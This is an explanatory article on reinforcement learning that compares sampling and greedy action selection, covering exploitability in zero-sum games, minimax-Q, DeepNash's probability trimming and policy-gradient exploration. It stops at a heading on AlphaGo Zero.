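# Sampling or taking the top action: how action selection in training affects a policy's robustness

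## How a policy picks its actions, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving rewards, which are numbers that measure success. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. It must then choose a single action. *Sampling* draws the action at random according to these probabilities, so an action with probability 0.2 is chosen about one time in five. *Greedy selection* always takes the action with the highest probability or value, called the argmax. The choice between the two methods affects what the agent learns, how easily an opponent can predict it, and how well it performs when conditions differ from those in training.

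A *rollout* is one run of the policy in its environment, such as a game of Go or half a minute of a simulated robot walking, and the record of its situations, actions and rewards. A rollout's return is the sum of its rewards, though many methods count later rewards less. Training uses the record to make the actions that led to high returns more likely.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt plus the text so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. The next situation is the old text with that token appended. Nothing in this environment is random, so all the randomness lies in the policy. Greedy selection, called *greedy decoding* for language models, therefore gives one fixed answer per prompt, while sampling can give a different answer each time.

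### From scores to actions

A neural network that serves as a policy usually puts out a score for each action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/\tau)}$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\tau$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that the designer sets. The function divides every score by the temperature, exponentiates the results to make them positive, and divides each exponential by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities. An action that scores one point more than another is 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, and 1.6 times as likely at temperature 2.

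The table shows the probabilities that several rules give to three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0. Its last column gives the *entropy*, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. With three actions, entropy ranges from zero, when one action has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when all three are equally likely.

| Rule | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy |
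| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Greedy selection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes how far apart the actions' probabilities are, but never their order. As it falls towards zero, the softmax policy approaches greedy selection. The last row is a *deterministic policy*, which always takes the same action in the same situation. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats such policies as the special case of a random policy in which one action has all the probability.

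Small differences at each step add up over a rollout. Suppose an agent meets ten situations in a row, each with the scores above. It takes the top action all ten times in fewer than 2% of rollouts at temperature 1, in about 24% at temperature 0.5, and in every rollout under greedy selection. Sampling therefore gives a learner a lot of variety, but the many departures from the top action hurt performance if the scores are right.

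The *epsilon-greedy* rule in the fourth row takes the top action except in a small share of moves, epsilon, when it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. The rule is simple, but *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, an early survey, objected that its random moves are no more likely to land on a promising alternative than on a hopeless one. In the table, the actions with scores 1 and 0 both get 3%. Softmax sampling gives the higher-scoring action a higher probability, though the survey warned that it does less well when the values of the actions are close.

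When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a tiny error can also abruptly switch which one a top-action rule picks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and a temperature of 1. When the estimated rewards are 4.90 and 5.10, epsilon-greedy selection takes the second action 95% of the time. If the estimates drift to 5.05 and 4.95, it takes the first action 95% of the time, while the softmax probability of the first action rises only from 0.45 to 0.53.

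The scores mean different things under different training methods. In value-based methods such as Q-learning, each score estimates the return that will follow an action, and the policy is defined as taking the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly to increase the return of the sampled behaviour. Taking the argmax of such a policy produces a new, deterministic policy that training did not directly optimize. When a robot's actions are continuous quantities like joint torques, there is no finite list to take a maximum over, and the usual counterpart of greedy selection is the mean of the policy's distribution.

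### Three places where the choice arises

Designers face the choice between sampling and greedy selection at three separate points, and a good deal of disagreement comes from running them together.

Almost every method adds some randomness to **the learner's own training rollouts**, because an agent gets no evidence about actions it never tries. The policy being learned need not be random itself. *Off-policy* methods learn about one policy from data that another gathered, so a designer can explore with a random policy and still end up with a greedy one, as *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) points out.

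**The training opponent's moves.** In *self-play*, the learner's opponent is the policy itself or an earlier version of it. Standard algorithms rarely treat the opponent's action rule as a separate decision. Murphy's pseudocode for multi-agent Q-learning has every agent act epsilon-greedily, and his pseudocode for a multi-agent policy-gradient method has every agent sample, so in both cases the learner and its opponents use the same rule. A designer could instead freeze a copy of the policy and make it play greedily while the learner continues to sample. The learner would then see only one reply from that opponent in each situation.

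*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a softmax policy and then deploying its greedy version as common, both in deep reinforcement learning and in the later training of language models. Practice varies, however. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) audited twelve published codebases for ProcGen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels. Eleven of them test agents on new levels, and all eleven sample the actions of policy-gradient agents in those tests. In nine, the evaluation code doesn't specify sampling explicitly, and the behavior comes from a default setting or from the training code.

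The action rule used in evaluation can greatly change a policy's score. Keshari trained policies on eight ProcGen games and tested the same weights with both sampled and greedy action selection, on levels not seen in training. In miner, the sampled policy scored 5.93 on average, while the greedy policy scored 0.60, which was worse than the 1.17 from uniformly random play. In fruitbot, greedy selection did better, scoring 25.79 against 22.89 for sampling. These results come from a single-author preprint with limited compute, six runs per game and rather lightly trained policies, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to stronger agents. They still show that a score is ambiguous if the action rule isn't reported.

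An argument about one of these places does not settle the others. The finished agent does not need to act randomly just because a learner needs random actions to explore. A greedy agent's higher test score does not show that greedy opponents would have been good to train against. Labels in published work can also be unreliable. Keshari notes that an evaluation program can be labelled deterministic even though it samples at every step.

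### What robustness means

"Robust" is also used loosely. A robust policy keeps performing well when something differs from training, but that can mean a different opponent, a different environment, or just a different situation for the agent.

**Low exploitability by an adapting opponent.** This meaning has an exact definition in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the first player's expected payoff when it plays policy $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\sigma$. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that simultaneous-move games of this type have a value $v$, the payoff that the first player can guarantee itself against any opponent and that the opponent can hold it down to. A *best response* to $\pi$ is the strategy that does best against $\pi$ in particular. The *exploitability* of $\pi$ is how much more than the value of the game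 a best response wins:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

This is the definition for a single player's strategy in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), rewritten from the first player's side. It limits how much a policy can lose to any opponent, so a policy with exploitability 0.1 scores, on average, at most 0.1 per game below the game's value.

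In rock-paper-scissors, a policy's exploitability depends on whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the game's value is zero, and exploitability is the average gain per game of an opponent who plays the best response. Against a policy that samples rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to play paper. Paper beats rock in half the games and loses to scissors in a quarter, so exploitability is 0.25. Under greedy selection, the same policy always plays rock, so paper wins every game and exploitability rises to 1. Only sampling all three moves with equal probability brings it down to zero. The opponent in this calculation knows the policy's exact probabilities but not its next draw, so randomness helps only by keeping that draw unpredictable.

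Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. Murphy and *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, take the average over the two players, so that for a pair of policies

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max_{\pi_1'} u(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1, \pi_2')\right]$$

The value of the game cancels when the two players' figures are added. This helps in large games, where the value is unknown. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) does not halve the sum, so its numbers are twice as large for the same pair of policies.

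Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to freeze the policy under test and train a new agent to do as well as it can against it. Freezing the policy turns the game into an ordinary single-agent task. An opponent trained only to beat one fixed policy is called an *adversarial policy*, and the policy it attacks is its *victim*. Such an attack gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A win shows that the victim has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better adversary might still succeed.

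**Robustness to environmental changes** means that a policy still gets good results when the task stays the same but its conditions or rewards change. For example, a robot that learned on dry floors might have to walk on wet ones or carry a heavier load, or the designers might change what earns a reward. Researchers can score a policy by its average or worst return over a range of such changes. No opponent is adapting to the policy, and a wet floor is equally slippery whatever the robot does, so being unpredictable gives no advantage. Any benefit from randomness would have to come from something else, such as the policy learning several ways to do the task.

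One kind of robustness is **getting good results in situations absent from training**, under the same rules. ProcGen tests this, and Keshari trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on 100 others from the same generator. Researchers usually summarize such results with the *generalization gap*, the return on training levels minus the return on new ones. A small gap can mean that the policy is robust or that it is bad everywhere. In the game heist, Keshari measured a gap of 1.54 for the sampled policies and 0.71 for their greedy versions, but the greedy versions scored below random play on both sets of levels.

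The three kinds of robustness partly overlap. An adversary may win by steering its victim into positions that never came up in training, in which case the victim's high exploitability and its poor behaviour in unfamiliar situations are the same fault. But a policy can have one kind of robustness without the others. For example, no opponent can beat a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, on average, but an agent that moves at random in a maze may take a very long time to get out.

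### Three views of what to do

One view is that a policy facing opponents should keep sampling its actions when deployed, because an opponent cannot prepare for a move that has not yet been sampled. Another is that a policy should sample in training, to learn about the alternatives, and then act greedily, to avoid wasting moves on actions it has learned are worse. A third is that robustness comes mainly from varying the opponents or environments the policy trains with, and much less from the policy's action rule.

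Only the first two contradict each other, and only about how the finished policy should pick actions, since both accept sampling in training. Their advocates also tend to have different tasks in mind, either games against an adapting opponent or control problems with no opponent. Varying the training opponents or environments can be combined with either rule at deployment, so when an experiment changes both the training variety and the action rule, it is hard to credit a robust result to the rule alone.

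## The case for staying random when deployed

The argument for continuing to sample actions after training comes from game theory and applies when opponents can study the policy and prepare a reply. In two-player zero-sum games, a policy can choose its actions with probabilities that an opponent cannot exploit, even if the opponent knows them exactly.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The first player wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability $p$. Its average score per round is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ against an opponent who always shows heads, and $1 - 2p$ against one who always shows tails. The opponent picks whichever side makes the first player's score negative. Since the value of the game is zero,

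$$\text{exploitability}(p) = |2p - 1|$$

Only $p = 0.5$ brings this down to zero. Suppose a learner gets very close and shows heads 51% of the time. An opponent who knows this will always show tails and gain 0.02 points per round. The greedy version of the same policy always shows heads, so the same opponent gains a full point per round, the largest loss possible in this game. Further training might bring the learner even closer to the optimum, to 0.501, but its greedy version would still lose every round.

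The example also shows that the probabilities in a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, don't rank the actions from best to worst. Suppose a match on heads pays the first player 3 points instead of 1. Showing heads with probability $p$ now earns, on average, $4p - 1$ against heads and $1 - 2p$ against tails. The lower of these two scores is highest when they are equal, at $p = 1/3$, which guarantees the first player an average of a third of a point per round. Against an opponent playing its own optimal mixture, heads and tails both earn that same average. Heads has a probability of 1/3 because that is how often it must appear to keep the opponent from gaining by favoring one side. Greedy selection would always show tails, the more probable action, and an opponent who always shows heads would then win a point every round.

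### When a player needs to mix

Von Neumann's result of 1928, the minimax theorem, covers every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma) = \min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,\sigma) = v$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the opponent replies knowing what it is. In the middle, the opponent commits first. The two values are equal, so a player with the right strategy loses nothing by revealing its probabilities in advance. This equality requires that both players be allowed to randomize. If matching pennies allowed only deterministic strategies, the left side would be −1 and the middle +1, because whoever committed first would lose every round.

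Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, describe the solution as a saddle point, a pair of strategies $(\pi^*, \sigma^*)$ for which, written from the first player's side,

$$u(\pi,\sigma^*) \le u(\pi^*,\sigma^*) \le u(\pi^*,\sigma) \quad \text{for all } \pi, \sigma$$

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

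The theorem allows mixed strategies, but not every game requires them. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced the need for them to the agent's uncertainty about its opponent's current move. In matching pennies, for example, neither player sees the other's coin before choosing. Hidden information has a similar effect when players take turns. A poker player who raised only with strong cards would reveal their strength by raising, so the player has to raise with some weak ones too.

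In chess and Go, players take turns and see the whole position. At the last decision of a game, the player to move can take the best move, and mixing in worse moves can't help. The same reasoning applies to the decision before it, and so on back to the start. The value of a position is therefore the maximum over one player's moves of the minimum over the other's, with no probabilities involved, and an optimal deterministic strategy exists. Littman notes that this also holds for backgammon, where the dice are random but players still take turns and see everything. The game-theoretic argument for mixing doesn't apply to these games. However, no Go program has found the optimal strategy, and adversaries have beaten strong ones, so experiments are needed to tell whether random moves would protect an imperfect program.

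Hidden information doesn't always make mixing necessary either. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, studied Dark Hex on a 3×3 board. Each player tries to connect two opposite edges without seeing the other's pieces, and a player who picks an occupied cell must pick another. They found a deterministic strategy with which the first player always wins, even if the opponent knows it in full. In the "abrupt" version, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, this rule lowers the first player's value from 1 to 0.38. The first player must mix to guarantee 0.38, because two deterministic strategies produce the same result every time they meet, so a deterministic strategy can guarantee only 1 or −1.

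### Littman's soccer players

Littman tested the argument on a two-player soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to move north, south, east or west or stand still, and the moves take effect in random order. A player scores by carrying the ball into the goal. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and, if carrying the ball, loses it to the other player, so a good defensive move is to stand where the attacker wants to go. In one position, a clever defender can block any deterministic attacker forever. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

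In place of Q-learning's single value per action, Littman's alternative, minimax-Q, stores a value $Q(s,a,o)$ for every pairing of the agent's action $a$ with an opponent's action $o$. It then defines the value of a situation as the most that the agent can guarantee by mixing:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

A standard optimization method, linear programming, finds the probabilities that achieve this maximum, and the agent samples its actions from them.

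Littman trained each algorithm for a million steps, once against a player that moved at random and once against another learner of the same kind. He then froze the four policies and tested them against the random player and against a deterministic player with hand-written rules. Finally, he used Q-learning to train a new challenger against each frozen policy. These challengers are an early example of adversarial policies. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

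| Opponent in the test | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written player | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Challenger trained to beat the policy | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Q-learning policy from self-play had the best record against both ordinary opponents, but it lost all of its roughly 1,200 completed games against its challenger. Littman attributed the collapse mostly to determinism, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. He attributed the policy's 76.3% win rate against one of the ordinary opponents to luck, because it happened to learn a defence that suited that opponent.

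The minimax-Q policies were beatable too. An optimal policy would break even against any challenger in a fair game, so Littman concluded that his had not finished converging. Their caution also made them slower to finish games against weak opponents. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the minimax-Q policy trained against that player completed 6,500 games, while the Q-learning policy with the same training completed 11,300, at nearly the same win rate.

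The experiment is weaker evidence about the action rule alone, because minimax-Q differs from Q-learning both in sampling its moves and in accounting for the opponent's actions when it estimates values. Littman did not test a greedy version of a minimax-Q policy, which would have separated the effects of these two differences.

Other researchers questioned freezing the policy after training. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recounts their objection that an agent that keeps learning may not need a random policy, because it can adjust whenever an opponent starts to exploit a habit. He accepted the point but still thought it reasonable to want a training method that produces a good fixed policy, as in other branches of machine learning. The case for sampling is therefore strongest when the policy stays fixed after deployment while its opponents adapt.

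### Exploitability in larger games

Littman's game was small enough to store every value in a table. In larger games, a neural network has to generalize across situations. Many researchers doubted that ordinary policy-gradient self-play could work when information is hidden, since the learners tend to cycle through strategies as they respond to each other. Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games: the two versions of Dark Hex, two similar versions of tic-tac-toe with unseen marks, and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations a player can tell apart. Their software computes exploitability exactly, without a trained adversary.

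In 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues compared three general policy-gradient methods with four algorithms designed for games of this kind. The general methods, including the widely used PPO (proximal policy optimization), matched or beat the specialized ones. Performance depended heavily on the *entropy coefficient* $\alpha$, which multiplies the policy's entropy to give a bonus in PPO's training objective. Average exploitability was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01.

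A simplified calculation shows what the bonus does. If the values $q(a)$ of the actions in one situation are fixed, the policy that maximizes average value plus $\alpha$ times entropy is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(q(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(q(b)/\alpha)}$$

This is the softmax function again, with the entropy coefficient as its temperature. If the estimated values of two actions differ by 0.1, a coefficient of 0.01 gives the better one 99.995% of the probability, which is practically greedy, while a coefficient of 0.1 gives it 73%. At an equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes have equal values, so any difference between their estimates is an error. A small coefficient turns that error into a nearly deterministic policy, much as greedy selection turned 0.51 into always heads. PPO rescales its estimates during training, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't predictions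 for the five games.

A large bonus, however, pulls the policy away from the equilibrium of the real game. In the version of matching pennies where heads pays 3, it would push the first player away from its optimal probability of 1/3. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the best policy found during a run of their method approaches the equilibrium of a game with such a bonus added, not that of the original game.

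The results support staying random only indirectly. Rudolph and colleagues varied the bonus during training but not the action rule afterwards. A larger bonus makes the final policy more random but also steadies learning, and either effect could have lowered exploitability. Policies that sampled their actions were also still exploitable. In a check on one of the three general methods, exploitability in abrupt Dark Hex was still around 0.20 after ten million steps, while solvers that store every situation in a table reached about 0.001. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, 0.20 means a best response would win about 60% of games. The researchers also caution that four of their five games are somewhat alike and that they tested only one algorithm from each of three specialized families, which have dozens of variants.

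Later work applied similar methods to much larger games, where nobody can compute exploitability. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Its training starts with strong regularization (pressures like the entropy bonus) and weakens it later so that it doesn't make the final policy worse. Ataraxos samples its starting arrangements and picks each move from a policy refined by search.

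The program played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. Sokota and colleagues told him that it would not adapt to his play and paid him extra for each win or draw, so he had time and motive to look for weaknesses. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. The match tested the program against an opponent who could adapt, though 20 games gave him far less practice than a trained adversary would get.

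Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO with an entropy bonus to train an agent for an online strategy game with simultaneous moves and a hidden map. The agent samples its moves in self-play, but the test for moving on to harder training games uses the greedy policy. One fixed version of the agent beat the player whom the community regards as its best ever by 189 games to 67, even though 256 games gave that player plenty of chances to learn the agent's habits. The ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, did not compare sampled with greedy play, so the result can't be attributed to randomness.

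### Bad moves and how DeepNash trims them

The main objection is that a learned policy isn't an equilibrium strategy. Softmax gives every legal action some probability, including terrible ones, so a policy that samples will eventually play them. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that the policy of DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, gave small probabilities to clear blunders that could lose a won game. A Stratego game can run to 2,000 moves, half of them by each player. A policy with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move will blunder at least once in 9.5% of games in which it makes 100 moves, and in 63% of games in which it makes 1,000.

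An opponent can exploit the blunders caused by sampling without predicting DeepNash's moves, just by avoiding attacks, shuffling its pieces about and waiting. Always taking the most likely action would remove the blunders but make DeepNash predictable, so Perolat and colleagues chose a compromise. Before each move, DeepNash drops every action with a probability below 3% and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then goes through the remaining actions from most to least likely, rounding each probability up to a multiple of 1/16, and discards whatever is left once the total reaches 1. When it arranges its pieces at the start, it rounds to multiples of 1/32.

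Suppose five moves have probabilities of 0.60, 0.33, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The last two fall below the threshold, and rescaling turns the others into about 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04. Rounding up to the nearest sixteenth gives the first move 10/16 and the second 6/16, which leaves no probability for the third. DeepNash then samples from the first two moves. The final stage of its training also used a trimmed policy, so that its estimates of future results reflected trimmed play.

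Rounding loses some precision. In matching pennies, it would change a policy's probability of showing heads from 51% to 9/16, raising exploitability from 0.02 to 0.125. That is much worse than plain sampling but far better than greedy selection, which loses a full point. Perolat and colleagues gave the same reason for limiting the trimming: a policy that became too deterministic would be exploitable.

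A more serious difficulty is that the threshold removes bluffs that work because they are rare, as well as blunders, since both have a low probability. Their values differ, however. At an equilibrium, a rare bluff is worth as much as the common moves, while a blunder is worth less. DeepNash has a second filter that uses this difference. It estimates an action's value by looking two moves ahead under favourable assumptions about the opponent's hidden pieces, and removes the action if even this optimistic estimate is clearly below the value of the current position. The filter affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns in its games against people. It made no significant difference in games between DeepNash and a copy without it, though the researchers thought it prevented some mistakes against people.

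With these adjustments, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and placed third in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues could not measure the program's exploitability because the game is too large.

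## The case for sampling in training and acting greedily afterwards

DeepNash keeps some randomness because a Stratego opponent could exploit a predictable player. Many tasks have no such opponent, and the usual plan there is to sample in training and act greedily afterwards. This plan assumes that an agent has to try actions it currently ranks low while it is learning, but not once training ends.

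### Why a policy learns from sampled actions

Take a task with one decision, where action $a$ earns reward $r(a)$ and a network with parameters $\theta$ sets the probabilities. The policy's average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,r(a)$. To improve it, a policy-gradient method needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

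The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ to put the factor $\pi_\theta(a)$ in front of each term, which turns the sum into an average over actions drawn from the policy. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling actions and averaging $r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$, without listing the rewards of all the actions.

Corrado and Hanna (2026), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, give the usual form for tasks with many steps:

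$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $d_\pi$ describes how often the policy visits each situation. The *advantage* $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that follows action $a$ minus the policy's average return from situation $s$.

If some other rule $b$ picks the actions, the average has the wrong weights. A designer can correct this by multiplying each term by $\pi_\theta(a)/b(a)$, as long as $b$ gives every action a nonzero probability. Greedy selection gives all actions but one a probability of zero, so there is no data on those actions to reweight.

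### A two-armed example

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The worse arm always pays 0.5 and the better one always pays 1. The agent's policy is a softmax over two scores, one for each arm, at temperature 1, and it currently gives the worse arm a probability of 0.6 and the better arm 0.4. If the agent chooses arm $a$ and the other arm is $b$, the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ is $1 - \pi(a)$ with respect to $a$'s score and $-\pi(b)$ with respect to $b$'s score.

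When the agent draws the worse arm, the update to that arm's score is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2. When it draws the better arm, the update to the worse arm's score is 1 × (−0.6) = −0.6. Most draws push the wrong way, but the rarer ones push three times as hard, and the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) = 0.6 \times 0.4 \times (0.5 - 1) = -0.12$$

Under sampling, the better arm's score rises on average by as much as the worse arm's falls, so the policy tends to shift toward the better arm. Under greedy rollouts, the agent always pulls the worse arm, and each update from this starting policy raises that arm's score by 0.2. With a step size of 1, the average sampled update would lower the worse arm's probability from 0.60 to 0.54, while one greedy update would raise it to 0.69.

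Most policy-gradient methods subtract a *baseline* from the reward. The baseline is a reference level that determines whether an outcome counts as good or bad. The table shows how subtracting it affects the worse arm's score.

| Rollouts | Baseline | Average update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled | None | −0.12 |
| Sampled | 0.5 | −0.12 |
| Greedy | None | +0.20 |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0.7 | −0.08 |

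Under sampling, the baseline cancels out of the average update because the gradients of $\log\pi$, weighted by the policy's probabilities, add up to zero. With greedy rollouts, it doesn't cancel. If the baseline is 0.5, which is what an agent would estimate after seeing only the worse arm, learning stops. The baseline of 0.7 in the last row moves the policy toward the better arm even though the agent never pulls it. But 0.7 is the policy's true average reward, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1, which the agent can't estimate from experience without trying both arms.

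A learner can also try both arms without choosing at random. If it estimates each arm's value, it can start with estimates that are far too high and always act greedily. Whichever arm it pulls gives less reward than estimated, so the learner lowers that arm's estimate and moves on to another. This works in simple problems whose rewards never change, but the exploration stops once the estimates have come down. Other rules add a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried arms and then pick the arm with the highest total.

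### When sampling still goes wrong

The formula holds on average over many draws, but a small batch can move the policy in the wrong direction. In an example from Corrado and Hanna, a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions with values of 20 and 15. If it draws the better action four times in ten visits and the other six times, the estimated gradient is proportional to 4 × 20 − 6 × 15 = −10, and the update makes the better action less likely. The chance of drawing the better action four or fewer times in ten is about 38%.

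Corrado and Hanna call these two values advantages, but true advantages average to zero under the policy, so these values work more like returns with no baseline. Subtracting their mean of 17.5 would leave +2.5 and −2.5, and the update from every sampled action would then move the policy in the right direction. The example overstates the danger for methods with a good baseline, but baselines in practice are estimates, so some of the danger remains.

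Learning requires data that matches the policy's probabilities, but the actions don't have to be drawn at random. Suppose the policy gives two actions equal probability, and in nine visits to a situation the agent has taken one four times and the other five. Under Corrado and Hanna's method, it takes the first action on the tenth visit, so the data matches the policy exactly. They proved that always taking the most under-sampled action makes the frequency of each situation in the data converge to its frequency under the policy. The proof covers problems with finitely many situations and actions, under a condition on how the policy moves between them. Finding the most under-sampled action is impractical when actions are continuous, so their algorithm trains a second policy to collect data and raises its probability of taking under-sampled actions. In simulated robotics and in tasks with discrete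 actions, the algorithm reduced the mismatch and learned from less data than ordinary sampling did.

A worse failure occurs when learning itself makes the policy stop sampling other actions. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tests the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, on two arms with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 counted as better than expected, so each pull of the bad arm made another more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the bad arm, and the largest step size had the highest share. The paper also proves that, with any fixed negative baseline, there is a positive probability of choosing the bad arm forever.

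Chung and colleagues called such behaviour *committal* and found that noisy gradients alone don't explain it. They tested a problem with three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0, where the policy started with only a 0.6% probability of choosing the best arm. With the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, some runs got stuck on the second-best arm, because that baseline can be below 0.7, and then choosing the second-best arm raises its probability. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, all 15 plotted runs reached the best arm. They also proved that learning converges to the best arm if the rule that collects the data keeps giving every action a large enough probability.

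*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) makes this measurable by defining an algorithm's *committal rate*. If the agent drew the same action $a$ forever and the combined probability of the other actions shrank like $1/t^\alpha$ after $t$ updates, the committal rate for $a$ would be $\alpha$. The paper proves that a low rate on inferior actions is necessary for an algorithm to reach the best policy with certainty when it learns from its own samples. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1. Training with greedy rollouts actually repeats one action in this way, so in the two-armed example without a baseline, the better arm's probability would shrink roughly like $1/t$ even though the agent had never pulled it.

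*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a baseline equal to the policy's average reward is enough for the natural policy gradient to reach the best policy. It also studies how the baseline makes the updates less quick to commit the policy to one action. These proofs mostly concern problems with a few arms and fixed rewards. However, Chung and colleagues saw baselines change the course of learning in a similar way in tasks with many steps.

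### Why the finished agent can act greedily

The argument for greedy selection after training assumes that the agent observes everything relevant to its situation and that the environment responds to its actions by fixed rules, which may include chance. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest average return available after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. An agent that mixes its actions and then plays as well as possible earns a weighted average of these values, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

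$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^*(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Taking the action with the highest $Q^*$ is therefore at least as good as any mixture of actions. The same holds in every later situation, so some deterministic policy is optimal. The argument works here because $Q^*$ doesn't depend on the agent's action probabilities. It fails in matching pennies because the opponent reacts to how often the player shows heads, which changes the value of showing heads.

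Both assumptions are needed, and the first can fail even without an opponent. Suppose a corridor has three squares, with the goal beyond the right-hand end. The agent starts at the left end, can move left or right, and loses a point per step. In the middle square, each move takes it the opposite way, and it can't tell the squares apart. An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two squares forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. The best policy without memory chooses "right" with a probability of about 0.59 and loses 11.6 points on average. An epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1 reaches the goal only because of its random moves, and loses more than 44 points if it favours "right" and more than 82 if it favours "left".

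The inequality also concerns the true values $Q^*$, whereas a trained agent has only estimates. Greedy selection is optimal if the estimates rank the best action first in every situation the agent meets. If they rank it second in some situation, a greedy agent makes the same mistake on every visit, while a sampling agent sometimes chooses the best action.

### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero choose moves

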